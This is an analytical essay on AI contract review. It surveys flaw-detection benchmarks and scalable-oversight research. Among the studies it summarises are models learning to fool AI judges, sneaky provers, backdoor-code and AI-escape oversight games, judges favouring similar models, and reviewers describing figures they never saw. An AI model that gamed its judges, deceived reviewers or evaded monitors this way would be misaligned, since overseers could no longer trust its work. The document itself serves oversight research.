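CLAUSE, a benchmark by Roy Choudhury and colleagues, is the largest test on contracts. It has 7,514 altered contracts, made from roughly 1,100 originals, with about 24,000 flaws in total. Some originals are commercial contracts from the CUAD collection, and most of the rest are non-disclosure agreements.

Five of the ten kinds of flaw make the contract conflict with itself, through ambiguous wording, an omission, inconsistent terminology, a misplaced clause or a plain inconsistency. The other five use the same methods to make it conflict with the law.

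Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, wrote the flaws. Its instructions included examples to imitate, such as a contract that allows 45 days to pay an invoice in one section but charges late fees after 30 days in another. Most of the examples are contradictions like this one, or gaps, and don't systematically favour one party. A few are closer to one-sided terms. In one, a supplier that had to meet a specification now only has to "make every effort" to do so, and the buyer's right to a full refund becomes a right to discuss the matter.

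A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the flaws and discarded the weak ones. Its instructions were to keep an internal contradiction only if "a reasonable reader would immediately recognize the sections as incompatible", and to reject any that were subtle or took legal expertise to identify. This filtering makes the answer key more reliable but removes the flaws that most resemble planted terms, so the tested models would probably do worse on well-hidden terms.

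### A detection rate of 92% that means little

Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all small or old models by now. The easiest task was a yes-or-no question about whether a contract contains any discrepancy. The models judged both original and altered contracts, apparently one at a time.

Take the CUAD contracts with ambiguities that conflict with the law. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a detection rate of 91.8%, a precision of 48.7% and an accuracy of 48.1%. It also had the highest F1 of the four models, 63.7%, and the paper ranks it first on that basis. The formula for F1 is:

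F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

These figures are enough to work out how often the model flagged clean contracts. Let *b* be the share of contracts with inserted flaws. The model correctly flags 0.918*b* of all contracts and misses 0.082*b*. Since 48.7% of its flags are correct, it raises 0.513 / 0.487, or about 1.05, wrong flags for every correct one, so the wrong flags come to 0.967*b*. The misses and the wrong flags together make up all its errors, which are 51.9% of its answers:

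0.082*b* + 0.967*b* = 0.519, so *b* = 0.495.

About half the contracts had inserted flaws. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 47.8% of all contracts (0.967 × 0.495), and 50.5% of all contracts were clean. It therefore flagged about 95% of the clean contracts, slightly more than the 92% of altered contracts it flagged.

A program that answered yes every time would have a precision of 49.5% and an F1 of 66%, which beats the leading model. The other three models' figures imply the same 50–50 split, so the calculation seems sound, and they give these results:

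| | Altered contracts flagged (published) | Clean contracts flagged (calculated) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.8% | about 95% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.5% | about 74% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.4% | about 88% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.6% | about 82% | 41.2% |
| Answering yes every time | 100% | 100% | 66% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model that flagged altered contracts more often than clean ones, and the difference was only about three percentage points. GPT-4o mini flagged clean contracts far more often than altered ones. The inserted flaws don't easily explain this. Perhaps the two groups of files differed in some other way, or the scoring contained a mistake.

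The problem may also lie in the question. Long commercial contracts often contain some discrepancy, so "yes" could be correct even for a contract that nobody altered. In that case, the models were not necessarily wrong, but the test can't measure whether they noticed the inserted flaw. This also suggests that customers would gain little by asking a model whether a contract contains any discrepancy.

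### Asking for the exact passage

In the second task, the model must decide whether the contract contradicts itself or the law. The prompt offers only these two labels, so guessing would be right about half the time. Scores ranged from 47% to 73%, depending on the model, the kind of flaw and the collection.

The third task is much more informative, because the model has to quote the faulty passage and explain it. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed between 42% and 69% of the flaws in the CUAD contracts, depending on the kind of flaw. It found about a third of the omissions that broke a law, which were among the hardest flaws to find. Between 76% and 86% of the passages it quoted matched no inserted flaw, although some of those may have been real problems in the original contract. Adding a worked example didn't reliably reduce the misses.

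GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models' explanations at about 4 out of 5 for clarity but only about 2 for completeness. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the four models tested. Even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. A customer could easily mistake a clear explanation for a complete one.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested each kind of flaw separately. They acknowledge that real contracts can contain several interacting problems, and leave these for future research. The harm in the renewal contract comes from such an interaction.

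### Errors inserted in scientific papers

A better-designed test covered newer models, but it used scientific papers instead of contracts. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. All the papers came out after the reviewing models' training data ended, so that data couldn't have included the correct versions.

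The researchers made four versions of each paper. One was clean, and the other three each contained up to four errors, with no more than one in each of the citations, numbers, mathematics and general argument. They graded the errors as subtle, clear or blatant. One blatant error changed the number of dwarf galaxies in an abstract from 14 to 140. A clear error gave a computing time of 6 minutes in a sentence that also claimed a 200-fold speedup from 13 hours, which would bring it to about 4 minutes. A subtle error changed the upper end of a range in an abstract from 0.34 to 0.35.

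Zubeldia and colleagues compared twelve reviewers. Six were single models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each tested with short and with long instructions), and two were versions of Claude Code, an agent that can run programs. Three were publicly available review tools. The last was Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which combines models from three companies and makes them check sources and calculations.

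A panel of three models judged whether each review had found each error. One researcher repeated this by hand for one paper and agreed with the panel in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

The best reviewers found most of the inserted errors. Skepthical found 71% of those in astrophysics documents and 77% in machine learning documents, and GPT-5.5 with long instructions found 61% and 81%. The three strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

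They also raised few clearly false alarms. Of Skepthical's 205 criticisms of the clean papers, only about seven were clearly wrong, according to the checks. Some of the others were debatable, and some identified real problems in the published papers. This supports the suspicion that many of CLAUSE's "clean" contracts also had flaws.

However, "subtle" here often means minor. The subtle errors in the general argument include typing mistakes, such as "affect" for "effect", which are easy to see and do almost no harm. In the machine-learning papers, reviewers found 71% of the subtle errors on average (leaving out the two weakest tools) but only 45% of the clear ones, such as a mention of preliminary checks that appear nowhere in the paper. A planted term does a lot of harm and is hard to see, so the 57% to 73% is probably a poor guide to how often these systems would catch one.

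The citation errors are a better guide. One clear error removed the words "for several leptonic channels" from a sentence about earlier research, which made a limited finding sound general. A drafter could remove a limit from a contract clause in the same way, and the sentence would still read well. With the same two tools excluded, the reviewers caught an average of 13% of the clear citation errors in astrophysics and 31% in machine learning.

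### What better instructions added

Detection rates varied widely by model. Given a single short request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

Zubeldia and colleagues then tried two longer sets of instructions. The 471-word set listed four kinds of error to look for and gave brief examples. The 5,946-word set also explained in detail how to look for them.

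| Detection rate | Short request | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, astrophysics | 60.5% | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, astrophysics | 36.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, astrophysics | 11.9% | 20.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.5, machine learning | 63.9% | 76.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, machine learning | 43.9% | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, machine learning | 11.1% | 48.9% | 51.1% |

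Naming the kinds of error accounted for most of the improvement. The longest instructions helped Gemini most and did almost nothing for GPT-5.5 in astrophysics, where it scored higher with the 471-word version. But with the 471-word version, 17% to 27% of the single models' criticisms of clean astrophysics papers were clearly wrong, compared with 3% to 6% with the longest instructions. In machine learning, the two versions were about equally bad on this measure.

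So a customer who types "review this contract" may get a much weaker review than the model can produce, and a page of instructions would probably be worth writing. But Zubeldia and colleagues knew which four kinds of error they had inserted, whereas a customer has to guess which traps to name.

### When tools and sources helped

Claude Code can run calculations and download papers, which the single models couldn't. With the long instructions, it found 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers, compared with 53% for the same Claude model without tools. The gain came from errors in numbers and mathematics, which a short program can check. In machine learning papers, which had fewer equations, the tools made no clear difference.

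With only the short request, Claude Code did worse than the plain model in both fields. In astrophysics, it read the paper and replied without writing any multi-line programs, whereas it wrote 21 with the long instructions.

Even then, it never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical's design forces it to fetch the cited papers and compare them with what the reviewed paper says about them. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors, while none of the other eleven reviewers found more than 27%.

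The forced look-up gave no advantage in machine learning, where Skepthical found 53% of the citation errors and three reviewers that looked nothing up found 58% to 60%. The models seemed able to recognise many false statements about this field from memory. More of the errors were easy to spot with general knowledge, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper.

An AI contract reviewer is usually in the same position as the astrophysics reviewers. It may be able to recall the relevant statute, but not a supplier's current price list or the email in which the salesperson promised a one-year term. A customer who wants the contract checked against these documents should supply them and require the check, since the reviewer may not use them just because it has access.

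Skepthical still missed more than half the citation errors in astrophysics. One likely reason is that it looks up at most 13 statements per paper, ten that seem important and three that seem suspicious.

Skepthical's overall lead was also less certain than it looks. It beat GPT-5.5 with the long instructions by nine points in astrophysics, but GPT-5.5 with the 471-word instructions came within two points of it in astrophysics and one point in machine learning. Chance could explain either of these smaller gaps.

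### Much lower rates in other tests

Other experiments with scientific papers have found far lower rates. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes a small model with 8 billion parameters, trained to review papers more like a careful person would. As the model reads, it keeps a log of the paper's claims and its own open questions, which it uses to decide which section to read next. If the introduction claims that a method works in many fields but the experiments cover only one, the model can go back and mark the claim as weak.

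In a test on 115 papers, each with one inserted error of reasoning, ProReviewer found 27% of the errors. The next best system found 21% using a model about fifty times as large, so the method of reading seems to matter as well as the size of the model.

Fang and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the final review listed it as a weakness. ProReviewer mostly missed inconsistent numbers and mistakes about cause and effect, but in some cases it had noted the error in its log and left it out of the review. A customer who reads only the final report would not learn of such a problem. Asking for the reviewer's full list of doubts might help, but it would also produce more false alarms.

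*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports the lowest rates, for two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 papers and made sure that each was detectable, usually by leaving the correct information elsewhere in the paper. With ordinary instructions, the models detected 12.1% of the errors. When also told to cross-check the paper's claims against its results, tables and figures, they detected 22.2%.

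Detection rates varied widely by type of error. When a paper called a result significant and Alharbi added a statistic that contradicted this, Pixtral-Large caught the error about two thirds of the time. But under the ordinary instructions, neither model caught any case in which Alharbi had reversed the direction of an effect so that, for example, accuracy "degrades" with a change that actually improves it. Reversed directions matter in contracts too, since "whichever is higher" and "whichever is lower" look equally normal.

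When the models received the figures as well as the text, they detected fewer of the flaws but gave the papers higher scores. Half the reviews based on text alone described figures the models had never received. If an AI contract reviewer described a schedule of charges that was missing from its copy, the customer might believe someone had checked it.

### Why the rates differ so much

| | Inserted flaws | Reviewer | What counts as a catch | Detection rate |
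|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Choudhury and colleagues | Contradictions and gaps in CUAD contracts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | The quoted passage shares a sentence with the flaw | 31% to 58%, by kind of flaw |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Four types of error in astrophysics papers | Skepthical | A panel of models agrees that the review found the error | 71% |
| Fang and colleagues | One reasoning error per paper | ProReviewer | The review lists the error as a weakness | 27% |
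| Alharbi | Contradictions in text, numbers and figures | Two older open models | The review gives the place and nature of the error, with a quotation | 12%, or 22% with the instruction to cross-check |

Most of the difference between the studies probably comes from the models. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same errors and request and found a gap of almost 50 percentage points, about as large as the gap between the studies. The two strict studies also used much weaker models, so their low rates, like CLAUSE's, are poor evidence about the best reviewers available today. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also have successors, which would probably find more of the errors.

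The type of flaw matters almost as much. With the long instructions, Claude Code found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics and 27% of the citation errors. It found 61% on average, but a drafter that knew these rates and could choose where to hide something would face a detection rate of 27%.

Scoring explains some of the remaining difference between the results. Alharbi's rule gives no credit to a review that criticizes the right table for the wrong reason, whereas the one-sentence rule in CLAUSE gives credit even if the explanation is useless. Alharbi's rule is better for a customer, because a vague complaint gives them nothing to negotiate about.

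### Flaws that contradict something

Nearly all the flaws in these tests contradict another sentence, a table, a statute or a cited paper. A thorough reviewer could find them by comparing each statement with the rest of the document. But the three clauses of the renewal contract are consistent with each other, so a reviewer could make every comparison, find no contradiction and approve the contract.

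The people and models that inserted these flaws also didn't try very hard to hide them. None of the four studies describes testing a flaw on a reviewer and keeping it only if the reviewer missed it, as OpenAI's contractors did with bugs in code. The altered Japanese clauses behind XLaw-JP-27B are closer to planted terms, but there is no published detection rate for them.

For both reasons, the same models would probably catch fewer planted terms than inserted errors, though it is hard to say how many fewer. A reviewer that looks for harm to its client as well as mistakes might catch some terms that a search for contradictions would miss.

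### Missing clauses and unusual deals

A missing clause may not contradict anything else in the contract, so a reviewer can notice it only by knowing what such contracts usually contain. *Generative Gap Filling* tests the extent of that knowledge by masking clauses.

The researchers began with three contracts. One was a booking agreement for a rapper's concert, with a clause that let the agency keep its commission even if the concert didn't take place. They hid the clause, described a concert that the rapper had cancelled after an injury, and asked whether the agency should get its commission, with four answers to choose from.

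Across the three contracts, six models chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 59% for lawyers and 55% for members of the public. But the models were right 68% of the time when they saw only the contract's title and the dispute. Reading the text made no clear difference to their accuracy on two of the contracts, but without it, their accuracy on the booking agreement fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing.

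The researchers also rewrote the three contracts to favour the other side and asked the same questions. Accuracy fell to 60%, lower than when the models had no contract. The researchers describe the models as "excessively obstinate" and treat 60% as a working estimate for deals that go against the norm.

Three contracts is a small sample, but a set of 119 recent commercial contracts gave nearly the same figure. The models were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual rule and 60% of the time when the clause reversed it. This split is approximate because another model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual. All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a usual rule. One of these clauses let a licence holder pass its rights on to anyone without asking the owner.

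In a separate test, the researchers hid one clause in each of 145 newly filed agreements and asked models a yes-or-no question about who should win a dispute. The models could often guess the winner from the description alone, so the researchers looked more closely at the disputes in which models mostly guessed wrong. Showing models the contract raised accuracy on these from 26% to 49%.

That is a big improvement, but tossing a coin would give 50%. The rest of the contract seems to have weakened the models' wrong expectations without showing them what the parties had agreed. The researchers chose this group of disputes after seeing the results, so the figures are only suggestive.

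The models made these mistakes about clauses they couldn't see, and they would surely do much better with the clause in front of them. So the figures show how strongly models expect the usual terms, not how often they detect unusual ones.

A customer could use those expectations to find a missing clause. Before giving the reviewer the contract, they could describe the deal in a sentence and ask which protections a customer would normally have. For a service contract, the list might well include a right to leave on reasonable notice, which the renewal contract gives only to the supplier.

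The order probably matters. The renewal contract favours the supplier throughout, so a model that has already read it might correctly infer that this supplier would never have agreed to let the customer leave, and therefore see nothing odd about the gap.

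## Does it matter if the drafter is stronger than the reviewer, or the same model?

A large supplier may draft its contracts with the best model on the market, while its customer reviews them with a free assistant. The customer then faces a capability gap, a difference in general ability between drafter and reviewer. If both sides use the same model, the worry is a shared blind spot, a flaw that several models all miss because companies trained them in similar ways.

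The tests with inserted flaws provide little evidence about either problem, because the models that wrote the flaws were usually no stronger than the best reviewers. Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, have measured both more directly. Their experiments mostly use games, school maths and code, so the results are only a rough guide to contracts.

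### Rating both sides like chess players

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If *gap* is the drafter's rating minus the reviewer's, the reviewer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*gap* / 400)).

With no gap, the reviewer wins half the time. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(400/400) is 10, so the reviewer wins 1 time in 11, or about 9%. It wins about 24% of the time at 200 points and 1% at 800.

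*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applied this to AI models. In each of four games, one model tried to get away with something and another tried to stop it. Every model played both roles and received a separate rating for each. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

They expected general ability to help only within a certain range. Below some level a model can't play at all, and above another level extra ability adds nothing. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw. So a drafter 400 points ahead in general ability may be much less than 400 points ahead at hiding one-sided terms.

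| Game | The overseer's task | Who gained more from general ability | Overseer's estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one secret killer | Overseers | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the side that is right | Overseers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must flag a backdoor in a short program | Attackers | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseers | 9.4% |

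The 51.7% for Debate is barely better than the 50% a coin toss would give. Two of the other figures are close to the ordinary formula's 9% only by coincidence, because the formula applies to ratings in the game and the table uses gaps in general ability. The figures assume the best possible chain of supervision, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. A customer with a single reviewer would do no better, and possibly worse.

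Of the four games, Backdoor Code is the closest to a planted term, and its 10% looks worse than the results of the actual games. Even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest auditors, so the 10% seems to come from extending the fitted lines beyond the models that Engels and colleagues tested.

They also found that stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among backdoors that worked, the attacker's general ability made no clear difference to whether the auditor caught them. This is mildly good news for customers, because getting a backdoor to work takes programming skill, whereas almost any current model can write a valid three-year renewal clause. A stronger drafter may therefore not gain much advantage. But the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors were often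 obvious to humans. A contract also gives a skilled drafter more room for subtlety than a short program does.

### Is it the gap, or just a weak reviewer?

When a stronger drafter fools a reviewer, the cause may be the drafter's strength or the reviewer's own weakness. Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. Wang trained two small models on school maths problems and rewarded them whenever an AI judge accepted their answers. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, like a reviewer with no reference text.

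The solvers learned to persuade the judges instead of getting better at maths. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of solver and judge, yet the judges accepted more and more answers. One accepted solution was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

The best judge, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, accepted about 16% to 22% of wrong answers before training and 47% to 54% later. The other judges ended up accepting 76% to 99%. How badly a judge did correlated more strongly with how well it could tell right from wrong answers at the start (a rank correlation of −0.69) than with how far ahead of the solver it was (−0.30, which could be chance).

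Wang also picked two comparisons in advance. One compared a judge six times the size of its solver with a larger judge five times the size of its own solver. The smaller judge's solver fooled it 3.5 times sooner, even though that judge had the greater size advantage.

With only 12 pairings, Wang can't formally separate the two explanations. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the solvers, so the experiment hardly tests a drafter that is stronger than its reviewer. It does show that a much weaker drafter can learn to get past a reviewer if it can practise on that reviewer thousands of times. A customer is therefore not safe just because their reviewer is stronger than the supplier's drafter.

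### Authors who meant to mislead

Two older studies from OpenAI come closer to planted terms, because the flawed texts were written to deceive the reader. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people wrote short summaries of stories and articles, some honest and some with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to detect, and recorded what each flaw was. Other people then looked for problems, alone or with eight criticisms written by a model.

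Readers found the deliberate flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms (each figure has a standard error of about five points). The readers' criticisms were about as sound either way. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, and 73% of those made without it. But readers still missed more than half the planted flaws even with an assistant, no time limit and the original text to check against.

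Saunders and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. People found something to criticise in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but less than 70% of the strongest models'. Stronger models were also better critics, and they improved faster at criticising their own work than at writing work that was hard to criticise. If the trend holds for contracts, a reviewer as strong as the drafter should be able to keep up. But the summaries in this comparison contained ordinary mistakes, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think that the trend was fundamental.

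Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a checker against a larger model that was trying to fool it. The larger model solved school maths problems. In its "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. Before each new round, the checker trained on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones. The checker had about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power.

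Over the rounds, the larger model needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the checker would accept. Bigger checkers were harder to fool. When the checker had about a hundredth of the larger model's computing power, no attack after the initial round succeeded within the 8,000 training steps allowed. A checker can therefore be useful against a much more capable model, at least for school maths and when the checker has been trained on the right kind of deception.

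Oddly, a checker the same size as the larger model did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a model can predict the mistakes of a checker very similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If their suspicion is right, the drafter's own model could be a worse reviewer than a smaller but different one.

Meanwhile the flaws became subtler. In a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws, people judging the sneaky solutions under time pressure got worse at it as training went on. The checker also learned from problems with known answers. A customer has no such answers for contracts, because nobody can supply a large set of real planted terms.

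A model trained to be easy to check solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that a weaker model can check. A supplier could attach a checkable restatement to its contract, much like the interpretations that Seth Godin wants each side's AI to write. But a supplier with something to hide has little reason to provide an accurate one.

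### Letting a second model object

A customer could have another model argue against the draft instead of making the reviewer stronger. Researchers call this approach "debate", and results so far are mixed.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming and logic puzzles. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, compared with a version in which only the answer's author argued for it. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong answers, without rejecting noticeably more correct ones.

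In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat its objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable after one independent criticism. Five pairings is a small number, but it is still sensible to get objections to a contract from a model that is better than the main reviewer, and then have the main reviewer check each one against the text.

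In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims. Human judges went from 41% correct before the debate to 58% afterwards. When a single model argued for one claim, right or wrong, the human judges did not improve (51% before and 49% after). The same may be true when a supplier's AI explains the supplier's contract.

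AI judges gained less from the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Panels of three to seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate as a group after the debate, no matter how the researchers combined their views. When all the panel members ran on the same model, those who started with the right answer but were in the minority abandoned it more often than those who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one. Panels that mixed models showed the opposite pattern. A customer who uses several reviewers should probably mix the models and collect every report before any reviewer sees the others' reports.

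Training can also teach a critic to mislead the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate training can keep a judge from becoming easy to exploit, but it also describes a related experiment on maths problems in which the critic learned to persuade a weaker judge with spurious objections. A contract reviewer trained to produce persuasive warnings could develop the same problem.

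### How much does a second reviewer add?

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of planted terms. If their misses are independent, both miss the same term only 30% × 30% = 9% of the time, so together they catch 91%. If they miss exactly the same terms, they still miss 30% between them, and the second reviewer has added nothing. (Real pairs could also do better than 9%, if each tends to catch what the other misses.)

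To find out where a real pair falls, researchers measure how often two models are both right or both wrong, then subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Good models agree a lot by chance. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time without having anything in common. The usual measure, called error consistency, is

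(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Error consistency is 0 when two models' errors overlap only as much as chance predicts and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items. The two reviewers above would agree 58% of the time by chance (49% both right, 9% both wrong). If they actually agree 76% of the time, their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.43, and they both miss the same 18% of the planted terms.

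For two reviewers with the same detection rate, error consistency equals the ordinary correlation between their misses. The next table shows how different correlations would affect the pair. The last column is for a drafter that has tested its wording on reviewer A and kept only terms that A misses.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss an average planted term | B misses a term chosen to get past A |
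|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.27 | 15% | 49% |
| 0.54 | 20% | 68% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

Even a modest correlation makes the results in the last column much worse. A second reviewer that normally misses 30% of planted terms may well miss half of the ones that got past reviewer A.

The correlations of 0.27 and 0.54 come from tests in which Zubeldia and colleagues inserted errors into scientific papers. They compared which errors six reviewing systems found in the astrophysics papers, and the correlations between pairs of systems ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54. The most similar pair, at 0.54, was a public review tool from Stanford and the combined results of three single models given only a short request. Skepthical and Claude Code with the long instructions, two of the best systems, had a correlation of 0.27. For errors in citations and numbers, that pair's correlation was about 0.04, so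 their misses on those errors were nearly independent.

Based on the published rates, Skepthical and Claude Code together would have found about 83% of the errors. Skepthical alone found 71%, and the pair would have found 89% if their misses had been fully independent. For citation errors, which most resemble a quietly removed limit in a contract, the combined rate would have been about 60%, up from 47%. That gain is worthwhile, but two nearly independent reviewers would still have missed about 40% of these errors.

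These two systems differed a lot even though Skepthical partly runs on the same Claude model as Claude Code, probably because Skepthical had to look up cited papers and Claude Code wrote its own calculations. So a second reviewer that works through payment scenarios may add more than one that rereads the contract, even if both run on the same model.

Using a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If two independent reviewers each wrongly flag 20% of sound contracts, together they will flag 36%. The customer could act only when both object, which would reduce false alarms to 4% but also lower the detection rate from 91% to 49%.

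### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two studies from 2025 suggest that a reviewer from a different company than the drafter will be less independent than a customer might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Wrong answers overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the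 two.

Some of this overlap may come from the questions rather than the models. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and an error in the answer key makes every good model appear to make the same mistake. But a well-planted term is also tempting, because its wording is meant to lead every reader to the same reassuring conclusion.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines the error-consistency measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

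The researchers also tested whether AI judges go easier on models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from a range of other models without seeing the correct answers. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's own, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation exists because better models deserve better scores, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate.

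Both studies measure similarity with multiple-choice questions, and all the models they used are now old. A wrong answer also isn't quite the same as a missed clause. Goel and colleagues note that they found a correlation and can't show that similarity causes the leniency. Still, the results suggest that ten customers using ten brands of reviewer don't have ten independent chances of catching a term, and the problem may get worse as reviewers improve.

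### Would a model recognise its own family's tricks?

A reviewer from the drafter's own model family could also have an advantage, because it may know the drafter's habits, such as where it tends to put exceptions or which phrases it uses to soften a burden. Elasky and colleagues provide some support for this. Their critic was a copy of the model whose answers it criticised, and it still helped the judge in three pairings. But the model writing those answers was trying to be right. A copy may catch the model's honest mistakes but miss something the model chose because it looked harmless.

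The tests on scientific papers include a small comparison between a model reviewing its own errors and reviewing another model's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the errors for the astrophysics papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those for the machine-learning papers. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed both sets. If Gemini were good at recognising its own errors, its detection rate should have improved more than the other reviewers' between the astrophysics and machine-learning papers. With the short request, Gemini found 12% of Claude's errors and 11% of its own, while the other two did slightly better on the machine-learning papers. Gemini gained more than the other two with the medium-length instructions and less with the longest ones. Because the pattern is inconsistent and the two fields differ in other ways, this is only weak evidence that authorship doesn't matter much.

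A customer might also hope that a model would notice if someone altered text it had written. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested a crude version of this on 19 open models. While a model was answering a simple question, the test replaced every "the" in its answer with an unrelated word such as "scarf". Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies included a remark that a word was out of place. Fewer than one in 1,000 replies mentioned that a word had been substituted.

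When the models did comment, they usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. One replied, "I was trying to be playful". Yet in all 19 models, the predictions for the following words became less certain after the swap, so the change had registered somewhere even when the reply didn't mention it. Saunders and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that their models could sometimes classify a summary as poor without being able to point out the flaw.

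Cetoli didn't ask the models to check anything, and the constant word swaps made most replies incoherent. The test also left out the largest commercial models. A reviewer with time to read a finished contract should do much better at spotting a stray "scarf". But a changed number looks far more natural than a scarf, so customers shouldn't count on the model that wrote a draft to detect that someone has since edited it.

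### Hiring a stronger reviewer

For many customers, the simplest way to deal with a capability gap is to pay for a better reviewer. In the test on Japanese model contracts, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.475, about twice the small model's 0.24.

The price of a review is also low compared with what is at stake. Zubeldia and colleagues put the cost of reviewing an astrophysics paper at about 55 cents for a single model with the long instructions, and $2.41 for Skepthical, which took about 24 minutes. A contract can be much longer than those papers, but even a review that cost ten times as much would be a tiny fraction of the extra 3,845 that the price floor adds to the renewal contract. Anyone who pays can use the best public models, so a business that relies on a weak reviewer for a large contract has usually chosen to. Consumers who rely on the assistant that came with their phone are in a worse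 position.

If suppliers and customers all buy the best model, they will often buy the same one. Neither side then has a stronger model, but the supplier can practise on an exact copy of the customer's reviewer, as Wang's solvers did on their judges. A customer with the strongest reviewer would therefore probably gain more from checking the contract against its own term sheet than from adding a second model that reads it in the same way.

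## What false alarms cost, and what people do with a warning

Even a very good reviewer protects a customer only if the customer acts on its warnings. Acting on them is harder when most are false, when there are dozens of true ones, or when the supplier won't change the contract.

### Most flags are wrong when planted terms are rare

Suppose one contract in 100 contains a planted term, and a reviewer flags 70% of the contracts with planted terms and 20% of the clean ones. These rates are invented. Out of 10,000 contracts, the reviewer would correctly flag 70 and wrongly flag 1,980, so only 3.4% of the flagged contracts would contain a planted term.

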